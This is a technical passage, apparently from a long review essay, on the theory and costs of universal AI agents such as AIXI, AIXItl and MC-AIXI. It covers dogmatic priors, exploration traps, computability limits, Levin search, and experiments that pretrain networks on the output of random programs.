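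Leike and Hutter lower AIXI's universal intelligence score in two ways. The first keeps the test fixed and gives AIXI a dogmatic prior from another machine. If that prior makes AIXI follow a policy that scores very badly, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. The second leaves AIXI unchanged and changes the machine used to measure it. The new machine puts 99.9% of the weight on a version of the two-door example in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while some other agents score at least 0.999. A similar change can make "do nothing" score arbitrarily close to the most intelligent policy.

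AIXI therefore has the highest score only on the machine that supplied its prior, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their proofs show that AIXI's optimality does not protect it from a bad choice of machine, which matters a great deal to anyone who cites that optimality as a reason to expect cures and inventions. But all the machines in the proofs are deliberately adversarial, so the proofs do not show that a machine chosen in good faith would paralyse AIXI.

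This problem does not arise in environments where the agent can see the complete state and can always return to any state it has left. A Bayesian agent that considers only such environments, and looks ever further ahead, learns to act optimally in them. No prior over these environments can lead it to expect a hell, because none of them contains one.

### More exploration

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, does this by adding phases in which it tries to learn as much as possible. Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp has the weak guarantee in all computable environments with any reference machine. But they warn that it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

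Even a very low rate of exploration can be fatal. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts the value of its actions without a model of the world and takes random actions at a small fixed rate. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible value, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about the rewards its behaviour brings. For a distance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem allows at most one random action in 10,000. If one of the four actions available at each step were fatal, the agent would survive about 40,000 steps on average, and it would still satisfy the theorem after it died.

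Thompson sampling explores less haphazardly. The agent draws one environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the true one. After a period long enough to contain most of the discounted reward, it draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the agent's expected gap from the best policy shrinks to zero. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary part, so the agent eventually pulls the lever. It then escapes the dogmatic prior's influence if there is no hell, but goes to hell if there is one.

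Leike and colleagues also measure regret, the total reward that an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. Behind the wrong door, regret grows by 1 at every step forever. They show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step falls to zero if the environment is recoverable. Roughly, this means that an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can still switch to the best policy and regain most of the reward it offers. In such environments, Thompson sampling largely removes the objection to breadth, because an unsuitable prior only delays the agent. Chemistry laboratories are mostly recoverable, since a failed reaction wastes only materials and time, but clinical trials are not.

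The time can still be long, and the theorem gives no bound on it. In an example adapted from the paper's, one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayesian agent that sticks to the first lever gets 10 less than the best possible total. Thompson sampling always acts as if its current guess about which lever gives 1 were correct, so it tries about 500 levers before finding the right one and loses about 500 in reward.

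Leike and colleagues themselves advise taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains a reward. More exploration makes the agent less dependent on its prior but more vulnerable to traps, which may be a bad trade-off when a choice is irreversible.

### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, so it is badly suited to a world with other agents that are trying to predict it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. These agents start with a prior over complete universes, each containing the agent.

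This matters when two copies of the same agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect. An agent that predicts itself expects that its copy will probably make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also build a prior that includes all computable universes and still contains the true universe when several such agents share it. This is an advance on the problem that expanding one learning agent's hypotheses to cover the others can make that agent too complex for their hypotheses to cover.

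The embedded theory helps much less with the problem of the two doors. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents settle into behaviour that is approximately best according to each agent's own beliefs about the universe. But a dogmatic AIXI that leaves a lever untouched is also doing what is best according to its own beliefs. The objection therefore applies to the choice of a prior over universes instead of a prior over environments.

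### Evidence from our world

The remaining reply, from the LessWrong discussion, is to give the agent a large record of past observations before it acts. If the record shows that people who went through the left door prospered, AIXI will go left too. It then does as well as the specialist, whose advantage came from the same kind of evidence. People know which mushrooms are poisonous because other people ate them, and a universal agent that can read about this need not repeat the experiment. This answers the objection for doors that somebody has already opened. The record may contain only indirect hints about unopened doors, but a specialist's designers have no better evidence and could do better only by a lucky guess.

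However, the record does not correct a dogmatic prior. The proof covers every history in which the agent has followed the dogma, and an agent whose dogma is to do nothing still follows it while reading the whole Internet Archive. Even if it reads about thousands of people who pulled the lever safely, the hell hypothesis remains consistent with the evidence, because it concerns only what will happen when this particular agent pulls the lever.

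Designers could choose the agent's actions during training and make it pull the lever. If nothing terrible happened, that would refute the hypothesis. But no training data could count against a slightly different hypothesis, that hell begins with the first forbidden action after training ends. On most reference machines, this hypothesis would need extra bits to specify the forbidden action and the date, so it would start with little weight, and an agent with good prospects would ignore it. On a badly chosen machine, it could outweigh everything else.

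## Theorems on computation: what breadth costs in running time

The theorems on prediction and action count observations and rewards but place no limit on an agent's computing time. AIXI could start with a sensible prior and a complete record of human science and still never finish choosing its first action.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI averages over every program that fits its history. Some programs run for a very long time before producing their next output, and others never produce it. No general method can tell the two apart, so a computer can never confirm that the average is complete.

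Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no shortcut avoids this problem. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. A world could then run a copy of the agent, as in the proof that no computable agent has even the weak guarantee. This world gives reward 0 until the agent's action differs from the copy's, and reward 1 at every step after that. It is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with some weight w, and it is consistent with everything AIXI sees there. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so its expected reward falls towards zero and eventually below w. But deviating from the copy would be worth at least w, because this hypothesis alone contributes that much. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the copy computes AIXI's actions.

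A quantity that no program can compute may still be limit computable, meaning that a program can give a series of answers that approaches the right one, although nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. For example, to find out whether a program ever halts, a computer can run it, answer "no" until it halts and then switch to "yes". The answer changes at most once, but a "no" is never certain to be final. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to be a useful guide to practical research, a condition that only some versions of AIXI meet.

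| Version of AIXI | Is the exact best action limit computable? | Is an action within ε of the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Not proved | Yes |
| Unlimited lifetime, original definition | No, on some reference machines | No, on some reference machines |
| Unlimited lifetime, revised definition | Not proved | Yes |

Choosing the exact best action is difficult because of ties. If two levers are equally good, the computer's estimates of their value may keep overtaking each other, so its choice never settles. An agent that accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best can ignore differences that small.

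The original definition causes a separate problem because it counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter describe a choice between a reward of 1, after which the world ends, and a tiny reward, after which the world continues without rewards. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward. To apply this rule, it has to know which hypotheses run forever, and that is harder than finding out what they predict next. The revised definition counts every reward the agent gets, however long the world lasts.

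These results do not make AIXI practical. Hutter notes that the answers converge extremely slowly, so an agent that must act on time needs a different algorithm.

### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is a general method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring 8,633 takes some work, for example, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side, checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer. A program of l bits gets 2^(−l) of the computing time, which is the same weight the universal prior gives an environment of l bits.

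If some program of l bits solves the problem, Levin search finds a solution in at most 2^l times the time it takes to run that program and check its answer. If running and checking take one second, Levin search needs up to 12 days for a 20-bit program, 35,000 years for a 40-bit program and over 36 billion years for a 60-bit program. A million computers working in parallel could find programs only about 20 bits longer in the same time.

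For a universal predictor in a deterministic world, each extra bit of program length adds at most one error but doubles the running time of Levin search. Breadth can therefore require little extra data but a prohibitive amount of computation.

The factor of 2^l has the advantage of staying the same as the problems get larger. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reports that researchers had applied Levin search successfully to some difficult machine learning problems. But Levin search needs a quick way to check each answer, and he notes that reinforcement learning doesn't meet this requirement. An agent often cannot check whether an action was the best one even after taking it.

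### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps per cycle. He first considered an agent that keeps AIXI's planning but averages only over environments with short, fast programs. In chess, that agent would be at least as good as any player that examines every line of play within t steps, but Hutter points out that such a player is very poor.

AIXItl therefore searches through complete agents instead of environments. Each candidate program proposes an action along with a rating, which is its estimate of the future reward it would earn. A bad program could give itself a high rating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

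1. Before its first action, it goes through every string of a chosen length, l_P, and finds the ones that are valid proofs of this kind.
2. It keeps the programs that these proofs cover, except those longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that misses the deadline gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest rating.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so a cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. At l = 100, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. If t is a billion steps, a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and programs for useful agents are usually much longer.

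The set-up takes even longer. AIXItl must examine 2^(l_P) strings, and checking each takes on the order of l_P² steps. For proofs of 1,000 bits, that is about 10^307 steps. AIXItl does this only once, but Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs, so the set-up would take longer than running any realistic number of cycles.

In return, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee covers ratings, which may differ from actual performance. Suppose program A has an expected reward of 0.7 and rates itself at 0.6, while program B has an expected reward of 0.9 but rates itself at 0 because it cannot justify a higher rating. Neither program overrates itself, and AIXItl follows A because A's rating is higher. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably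 long to justify them. A large neural network could easily be such a program, since people judge networks by testing them and rarely prove anything about their expected reward.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents a family of agents with no fixed limit on program length. These agents cover more environments, but searching through those environments takes no less computation.

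### Within a factor of five

Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids the factor of 2^l in the part of its running time that grows with the problem. It takes a precise description of a problem and searches for faster programs that provably solve it. Three processes run at the same time:

- The first gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit.
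- The second also gets 10%. It works out what those time limits are for the particular input.
- The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs whichever program currently has the lowest time limit, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time.

Let p be any program with such a proof, and let T be its time limit for the input. Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5 · T + d · (time needed to calculate T) + c

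The factor of 5 comes from the third process. If a program needs 600 steps, the process first uses 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 steps on attempts that are too short, then succeeds on the next attempt, which allows 1,024 steps. All the attempts together take less than four times the steps the program needs. Since the process gets only 80% of the computing time, the factor is 4 / 0.8 = 5.

The constant d comes from the second process, which divides its time among all the time limits that the first process has found. If the program and the formula for its time limit are together m bits long, they get 2^(−m) of that 10%, so the calculation takes 10 · 2^m times as long. The third process may be in the middle of a long attempt when the result arrives, which can add another factor of 4, so d is 40 · 2^m.

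The constant c is the time spent finding the proof. For a proof of n bits, the first process may have to check up to 2^(n+1) strings, at about n² steps each. With the same factor of 40, a 1,000-bit proof takes roughly 10^309 steps to find. The program that someone wants to speed up usually takes far fewer. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the standard method takes about 2n³ steps, so c would exceed the running time of the multiplication itself unless the tables had around 10^103 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

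Hutter calls these constants "tremendous" and presents his theorem partly as a warning against ignoring constants. The algorithm has to find the proof only once for all inputs, but even one search of this length is impossible. He suggests a good theorem prover could shorten the search.

The algorithm also requires a precisely specified problem, and Hutter says it does not help at all with poorly specified ones. Multiplying tables of numbers is specified precisely enough, but finding a drug that cures a disease is not, because no proof about a program can establish how patients will respond to a molecule.

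### How complex a general predictor must be

All of these algorithms are short programs. AIXItl needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the values of its limits, so doubling the time limit t adds about one bit to its length. This brevity does not prove that general intelligence needs only a short program and a fast enough computer. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg wrote that attempts to make universal AI practical had produced "a mere shadow" of the theory, and asked whether this reflected a lack of ingenuity or a fundamental limit.

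In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) had already proved one such limit. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence of 0s and 1s if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes. He proves that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

The proof again uses a program that contains a copy of the predictor. The program runs the copy and always outputs the symbol that the copy did not predict. It is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence that a program of little more than 1,000 bits can generate. Randomizing the predictor doesn't help much, because the program can output whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability.

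Some predictors reach this limit. Legg builds one that runs all programs of up to n bits and uses the extra bits to store how many of them produce endless sequences. The predictor uses this number to determine when to stop waiting for the others. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no program can calculate it for every n.

A very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences, such as any string of a million coin tosses repeated forever. Legg also proved that one short predictor learns every sequence that a program can generate reasonably quickly, meaning that from some point on the program takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce the nth symbol. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol from the first program whose output matches. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore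 ones that nobody could generate in practice. A LessWrong commenter overstated the theorem by summarizing it as showing that great intelligence is necessarily highly complex.

A short general algorithm can thus predict all practical sequences if running time doesn't matter. After 50 symbols, however, Legg's short predictor needs up to about 5 × 10^30 steps for its next prediction. If the true program has 500 bits, the predictor does not try it until it has received 500 symbols, and each prediction then takes up to about 10^301 steps.

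A predictor that is both short and fast must give up some breadth. A program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, which takes hardly longer per symbol than predicting. So if a short predictor needs a second per symbol, some short program that also needs about a second per symbol will produce a sequence the predictor gets wrong every time. To predict that sequence too, the predictor must become slower or contain more built-in information.

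A fast learner could still do well in our world, because few natural processes contain a copy of the learner and do the opposite of what it predicts. The same argument would apply to people if a computer could simulate them, yet people do science. The theorem also concerns only what a predictor contains before it receives any data, and a short learning program can acquire a great deal of complexity from a large archive.

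Legg's last result is that, beyond a complexity he estimates at around 1,000 bits, no consistent mathematical system of a given kind can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even if the predictor does learn them. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### The dispute over brute force

In another LessWrong discussion, a supporter of AIXItl claimed that Hutter had proved it to be at least as good as the provably best agent with the same limits on time and length. They thought that the best general agent would fit into a few hundred lines of code, whereas narrow human abilities such as vision, language and humour are hard to program.

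A critic called the proof "trivial, uninteresting, and utterly useless", arguing that AIXItl is basically brute-force search. On this view, the theorem establishes only that nothing beats brute force when all candidate solutions are equally likely and a failed attempt gives no hint about where to look next. The critic argued that real problems are not like this. For example, every machine must obey the second law of thermodynamics, and an agent with that knowledge built in should do better. The critic concluded that building an agent that beats AIXItl on real problems would be trivial. The supporter replied that AIXItl does not search through solutions by brute force and cited Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

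AIXItl applies brute force to programs. It goes through every possible proof and runs every program that passes, and the paper the supporter cited gives the running time as 2^l · t. The programs can use any method their limits allow. If a lock clicks when a digit is right, AIXItl can follow a program that detects the clicks instead of trying every code.

The critic is wrong that the theorem assumes equal weights for all solutions. That assumption belongs to the no-free-lunch theorems. AIXItl's ratings are estimates of reward under the universal prior, which strongly favours worlds with patterns. An agent that uses thermodynamics is also one of AIXItl's candidates if it is short and fast enough and has the required proof.

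But the theorem's comparison heavily favors AIXItl, because its rivals get t steps per action while it gets about t · 2^l. If AIXItl and a specialist each get 10^18 steps instead, then with l = 100, AIXItl cannot give each program even one step. With l = 30, it can give each program about a billion steps, but the guarantee then covers only programs of 30 bits or fewer. The specialist can use all 10^18 steps on one good method of any length that fits in memory. So the critic is right that specialists win on real problems when computing power is equal, as an ordinary chess program demonstrates. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from finite energy also applies here, since AIXItl uses nearly all of its computation on useless programs.

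The supporter correctly suggested that a clever choice of programming language could reduce the constants, if somebody knew which language to choose. A language in which the right agent can be written in 30 bits instead of 100 would cut the running time by a factor of 2^70, or about 10^21. However, choosing that language means building in knowledge about which agents are useful, much as the designers of a specialist do.

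### Planning in a known world

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works may be unable to find the best plan. Leike and Hutter summarise what researchers have proved about the worst case:

| What the agent faces | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| A known world whose complete state it can see | Time grows moderately with the number of states |
| A known world that it sees only in part, over a limited period | PSPACE-complete: every known method takes exponential time in the worst case |
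| A known world that it sees only in part, with no time limit | No program can solve every case |

The result in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of states can be huge. A factory with 100 machines, each on or off, has 2^100 states. The result in the second row holds even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state, as in a series of medical tests.

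Some exponential estimates in this field rest on conjectures such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a standard logic puzzle takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If one is correct, some problems may take less time than researchers assumed, but problems that no program can solve would remain unsolvable.

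These limits also apply to specialists, which can avoid them only because their problems are not the worst case. Suppose that each machine in the factory adds or subtracts a fixed amount of profit, whatever the others do. A planner that treats every combination as unrelated has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings to compare. A specialist that knows the effects add up needs only 101 measurements, one with everything off and one more as each machine is turned on. If the machines affected each other in no regular way, this method would fail, and the specialist would do no better than the general planner.

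A general agent can use the same shortcut once it discovers that the effects add up. It might notice this after a few dozen measurements if additive effects are among the first patterns it tries. If it has to search all short programs for the pattern, this could take longer than comparing every setting. So Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI considers only a restricted class of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all.

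## Controlled experiments with broad and narrow learners

MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues, replaces AIXI's full range of hypotheses with context trees, which predict the next bit of the agent's experience from the bits just before it. One branch of a tree may use only the last two or three bits, while another uses dozens. MC-AIXI averages the predictions of all the trees up to a chosen depth, giving simpler trees more weight. It plans by using these predictions to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures, up to 12 cycles ahead, and takes the action with the best simulated results.

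The researchers tested MC-AIXI on nine games without telling it the rules. In Tiger, for example, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also give up one point to listen, which gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. MC-AIXI receives only strings of bits, so it has to discover what each action does. The table shows how much experience and computing time it needed to play eight of the games at or near the best possible level.

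| Game | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

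The opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best response is to play scissors against the random moves. This breaks even on average in those rounds, but a third of the time the opponent wins with rock, and the agent is then certain to win the next round by playing paper. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round. MC-AIXI matched that average without being told that losing a round could be useful.

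Extended Tiger requires a longer plan. The agent starts on a chair, can learn about the tiger only by listening while seated, and has to stand up before it can open a door. When the researchers replaced MC-AIXI's planner with a simpler one that tries each possible next action and then acts at random, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

MC-AIXI did at least as well as two other general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison. But a specialist that knew the rules could calculate a good strategy for most of these games without any experience. MC-AIXI needed at least 2,500 cycles of experience, and as many as 5 million for Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck.

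Because MC-AIXI lacked knowledge, it also went through failed trials, which its scores leave out. Veness and colleagues let it explore first, then measured its reward over 5,000 cycles with exploration switched off. In Tiger, it began by acting at random 99% of the time and slowly reduced this share, so about 9,100 of its first 25,000 actions were random. A random action in Tiger loses about 30 points on average, for a total loss of roughly 275,000 points. At 1.12 points per cycle, the trained agent would need about 250,000 cycles to make up this loss.

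The agent can always earn back what it loses because none of these games contains a trap. An agent that meets the tiger plays again. The theorem that supports MC-AIXI's long-run performance also covers only environments where the agent can recover from every mistake.

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the agent observes only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough signal for the smell of food. The game has about 10^60 possible states. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. It kept improving with more experience and simulation.

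These results are good evidence that one learning method can master quite different small games, but they provide little evidence of universality, because context trees cannot express most computable patterns. The trees used at most the last 96 bits, so the agent would have treated an event that depended on something much earlier as random. The researchers also chose the memory, planning depth and amount of exploration separately for each game, and a truly general agent would have to choose these itself.

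### Tests on random environments

Legg and Hutter left the construction of a workable intelligence test to later work, which they expected to be a significant project. Legg and Veness (2011) made a first attempt in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, using a sample of environments. If a computer chooses each bit of a program by a fair coin toss, it generates a particular program of l bits with probability 2^(−l), which is roughly the weight that universal intelligence gives to the environment the program produces. The agent's average reward over many environments sampled this way therefore estimates its universal intelligence score.

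Sampling estimates the total well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of the average over 10,000 environments is at most 0.005. But an environment that takes a 40-bit program would come up only about once in a trillion draws. The test will therefore almost never include any particular complicated environment, so its results don't answer the original objection.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) noted in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that researchers had proved many theorems about AIXI and related agents but had not studied how these agents behave in practice. They compared several of them on gridworlds, small maps of squares that the agent can see only in part, and released the code. They present the results as qualitative illustrations. Gridworlds are good for checking whether an agent explores as the theory predicts, because the experimenter knows the best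 policy, but they are too simple to show how much of a disadvantage breadth would be in a laboratory.

### Training on the output of random programs

More recent experiments train neural networks to become broad predictors. They bear more directly on the objection, because the training data come from random programs and contain nothing specific to our world.

The method uses the same coin-tossing as the intelligence test. A computer writes and runs random programs, and a network learns to predict their outputs one symbol at a time. Suppose that 1,000 of the outputs begin with 0101 and that 900 of those continue with 0. The network's average loss is lowest if it gives 0 a probability of 90% after seeing 0101. With enough samples, that probability matches the one an ideal predictor would assign under the universal prior. The network does not have to search for the programs that could have produced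 0101, because the frequencies in its training data already reflect them. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes little compute.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Universal Predictors* that this procedure approaches the universal predictor as the number of samples and the limits on the programs increase. They assume that the network can represent and learn the right probabilities, an assumption they call unrealistic. In practice, they had to limit each program to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells because some programs run forever.

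They also changed the sampling to favour interesting programs, because most random ones are dull. This raised the yield by a factor of 137. They prove that the change preserves universality as long as every program still has some chance of appearing and the sampling rule meets some mild conditions. It is equivalent to choosing a different reference machine.

The researchers trained several kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. They also trained networks on two other types of data for comparison.

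In the first comparison, each symbol depended on a varying number of earlier ones. Context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI, is the best possible predictor for these data. After training, the largest transformer (the type of network used in language models) matched it almost exactly, despite being a more flexible learner that wasn't designed for this task. Context-tree weighting can predict well from its first sequence without such training because it has the right assumptions built in.

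The second comparison used 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Larger networks did better when trained directly on these tasks. The researchers then gave the same tasks to networks trained only on random programs. The transformers showed a "small increase in accuracy", which suggests that they had learned some reusable patterns but were far from mastering the tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs need not resemble the problems people want to solve, whereas language models train on books and code that people wrote.

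All the networks had a lower loss on the outputs of random programs than a bound calculated from those programs. The bound is loose, so this does not show that the networks were close to ideal. They had more trouble with the outputs of longer programs, as the theory predicts. Transformers also failed on the comparison data when the sequences grew from 256 to 1,024 symbols. A true universal predictor would have used the extra symbols to improve.

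### Transfer to real data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used random neural networks in place of random programs. Each network turns a string of random characters into one that is partly predictable, and the next network can add more structure. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such strings and then tested them, without further training, on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code.

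The baseline was a Markov model, which predicts the next character from up to five previous ones and learns from the same 512 characters of context as the transformers. On real data, the transformers did substantially better than the baseline and improved with size. On most of the artificial test sets, they did not beat it. One of these sets consists of six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. A perfect predictor would have a loss of only half a bit per character, but the transformers never solved it. They seem to have learned rough regularities that many kinds of data share, such as the tendency of frequent characters to stay frequent, rather than a general ability to find short programs.

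Bloem also measured how much data the artificial training saved. When trained further on Wikipedia or Linux source code, the prepared network reached its final level about a million examples sooner than a network that started from nothing, and both ended at a similar level. If every example takes the same amount of computation, about 20 such uses would save as much computation as the 20 million artificial examples required. The saving could matter much more in a field where data are scarce, such as the study of a rare disease, because computing time is easier to get than patient records.

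The choice of random source also mattered. Random networks worked better than a random-program generator like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, even when Bloem adjusted the generator's limits to make the running times comparable. Bloem suggests this may be because the networks run faster on graphics processors, or because their natural patterns are closer to those of human language. One source can therefore be considerably more useful than another for learning about this world, even if both aim at universality.

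In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), one network learns which programs to write while a second learns to predict their outputs. Cowsik and colleagues reward the first network for programs that would push the second further in the direction in which it has recently been learning. Programs that the second network has already mastered therefore get little reward, and so do programs that print random bytes. Rewarding the first network simply for outputs that are hard to predict does not work, because random bytes are very hard to predict but the second network can learn nothing from them.

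Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the second one got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, melodies and code. Its loss followed a power law:

loss = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the amount of computation, E is the level that the loss approaches, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. For most of the datasets, α was comparable to its value for networks that train directly on natural data. The losses therefore fall at similar rates, but they can still differ in size. If α were 0.1, halving the part of the loss above E would take 1,024 times as much computation, so a network that started far behind could stay behind for a long time.

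Training on random programs, however long, also cannot teach a network that Paris is the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts "contingent information" and expect only more general patterns, such as copying and nesting, to carry over. They used natural data only to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they acknowledge that this let a little information in.

Two of their comparisons bear on the disadvantages of breadth. Networks trained on programs from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly than networks trained with self-play, although both methods draw on the same space of programs. Access to every computable pattern was evidently of limited use without a good way to choose among them. Networks trained on artificial grammars did well on text and similar data but less consistently on images and sound. The grammars build in a specialized assumption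 about language, and they helped mainly on data that fits it.

Artificial data can also prepare a model for ordinary training. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a transformer first learned to predict patterns of cells that change according to rules set by small neural networks. It then trained on human language, where it learned faster and made better predictions than it would have without the first stage. Starting with the cell patterns also worked better than starting with either of two collections of web text. The transfer was positive even though the patterns contain no words. However, the researchers selected automata of suitable complexity, so the result does not show that arbitrary computation would help as much.

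*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on data produced by simple algorithms had similar benefits for language, code and informal mathematics, and that these benefits persisted after further training for particular tasks. Different algorithms improved different skills. This looks more like training several useful skills than progress towards one universal ability, and someone still has to choose which algorithms to use.

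### Errors in rare environments

Researchers disagree about how close such networks come to the universal predictor. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in the review article *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that learning to predict large and diverse data amounts to compressing them and averaging over possible explanations, much as the universal predictor does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low prediction loss is weak evidence for this. A model can exploit the frequencies of symbols and phrases without weighting each explanation according to the length of its program.

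The difference is clear in a string such as 123456789101112…, which a very short program can print. Over the whole infinite string, all digits are equally frequent, as are all pairs and all triples, so frequencies alone are almost no help. One of Bloem's artificial test sets consists of consecutive numbers written this way, and the transformers did only slightly better on it than the Markov model. This supports the critics, at least for Bloem's fairly small networks. But even if a larger model continued the sequence perfectly, that would not show that its weights match the universal prior.

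Li and Teng (2026) work out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* what happens if a network comes close to the ideal predictor but does not quite reach it. Let η be the amount by which the network's average total loss exceeds the ideal predictor's. The extra error in one particular environment can then be as large as about

η / (weight of the environment)

or, under the universal prior, η · 2^(K(μ)). This is the same exponential factor that makes a high universal intelligence score compatible with failure in a complicated environment.

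The proof uses a predictor that fails only when the training data starts with a rare string. Suppose this string has a one in a million chance of appearing, and that when it does, the predictor tosses a coin for each of the next 10,000 symbols. Each toss adds at most one bit of loss, so the average total loss rises by at most 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits. This increase would be too small to notice on a benchmark. But in an environment that always starts with the rare string and then continues in a simple way, the predictor makes about 5,000 mistakes that an ideal predictor would have avoided.

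The construction is deliberately adversarial. It shows that no average score can rule out hidden errors of this kind, but not that real networks have them. Li and Teng prove that if the errors are instead averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, the extra error is only about as large as η. They also cover intermediate cases, in which no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training. The average error is then at most on the order of log C + C · η.

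Developers who expect to use a predictor on protein data can therefore include more protein data in its training, which reduces C. This makes a broad predictor safer in fields that someone has thought of, but it does little for the unfamiliar ones that were the reason for wanting breadth.

Acting on the predictions can increase the effect of their errors. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent that plans with an approximate predictor trained on data from an earlier policy, which may have rarely taken certain actions. Suppose the earlier policy pulled a lever in one episode out of 1,000 and the finished agent pulls it in every episode. Errors that follow the lever pull then count up to 1,000 times as much as they did in training. Suwandi proves that this factor can multiply with Li and Teng's, so a rare action in a rare environment can be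 worse than either alone.

A planner is also likely to find such errors. If the predictor gives a mistakenly large estimate of the reward behind the lever, the planner will choose the lever because of that estimate, whereas a forecaster would come across the mistake only by chance.

Suwandi gives a bound for agents whose total reward lies in a limited range, say from 0 to 1. The error in the value of a plan is at most

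δ + √(c · η · ln 2 / 2)

where δ is the chance that the plan leads somewhere more than c times as common under the plan as in training. With δ = 5%, c = 100 and η = 0.0001 bits, the error is at most about 0.11. More training can shrink the second term, but only experience of the neglected actions can shrink the first. For an agent in a laboratory, that means running the experiments that nobody has run.

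### One network for text, images and sound

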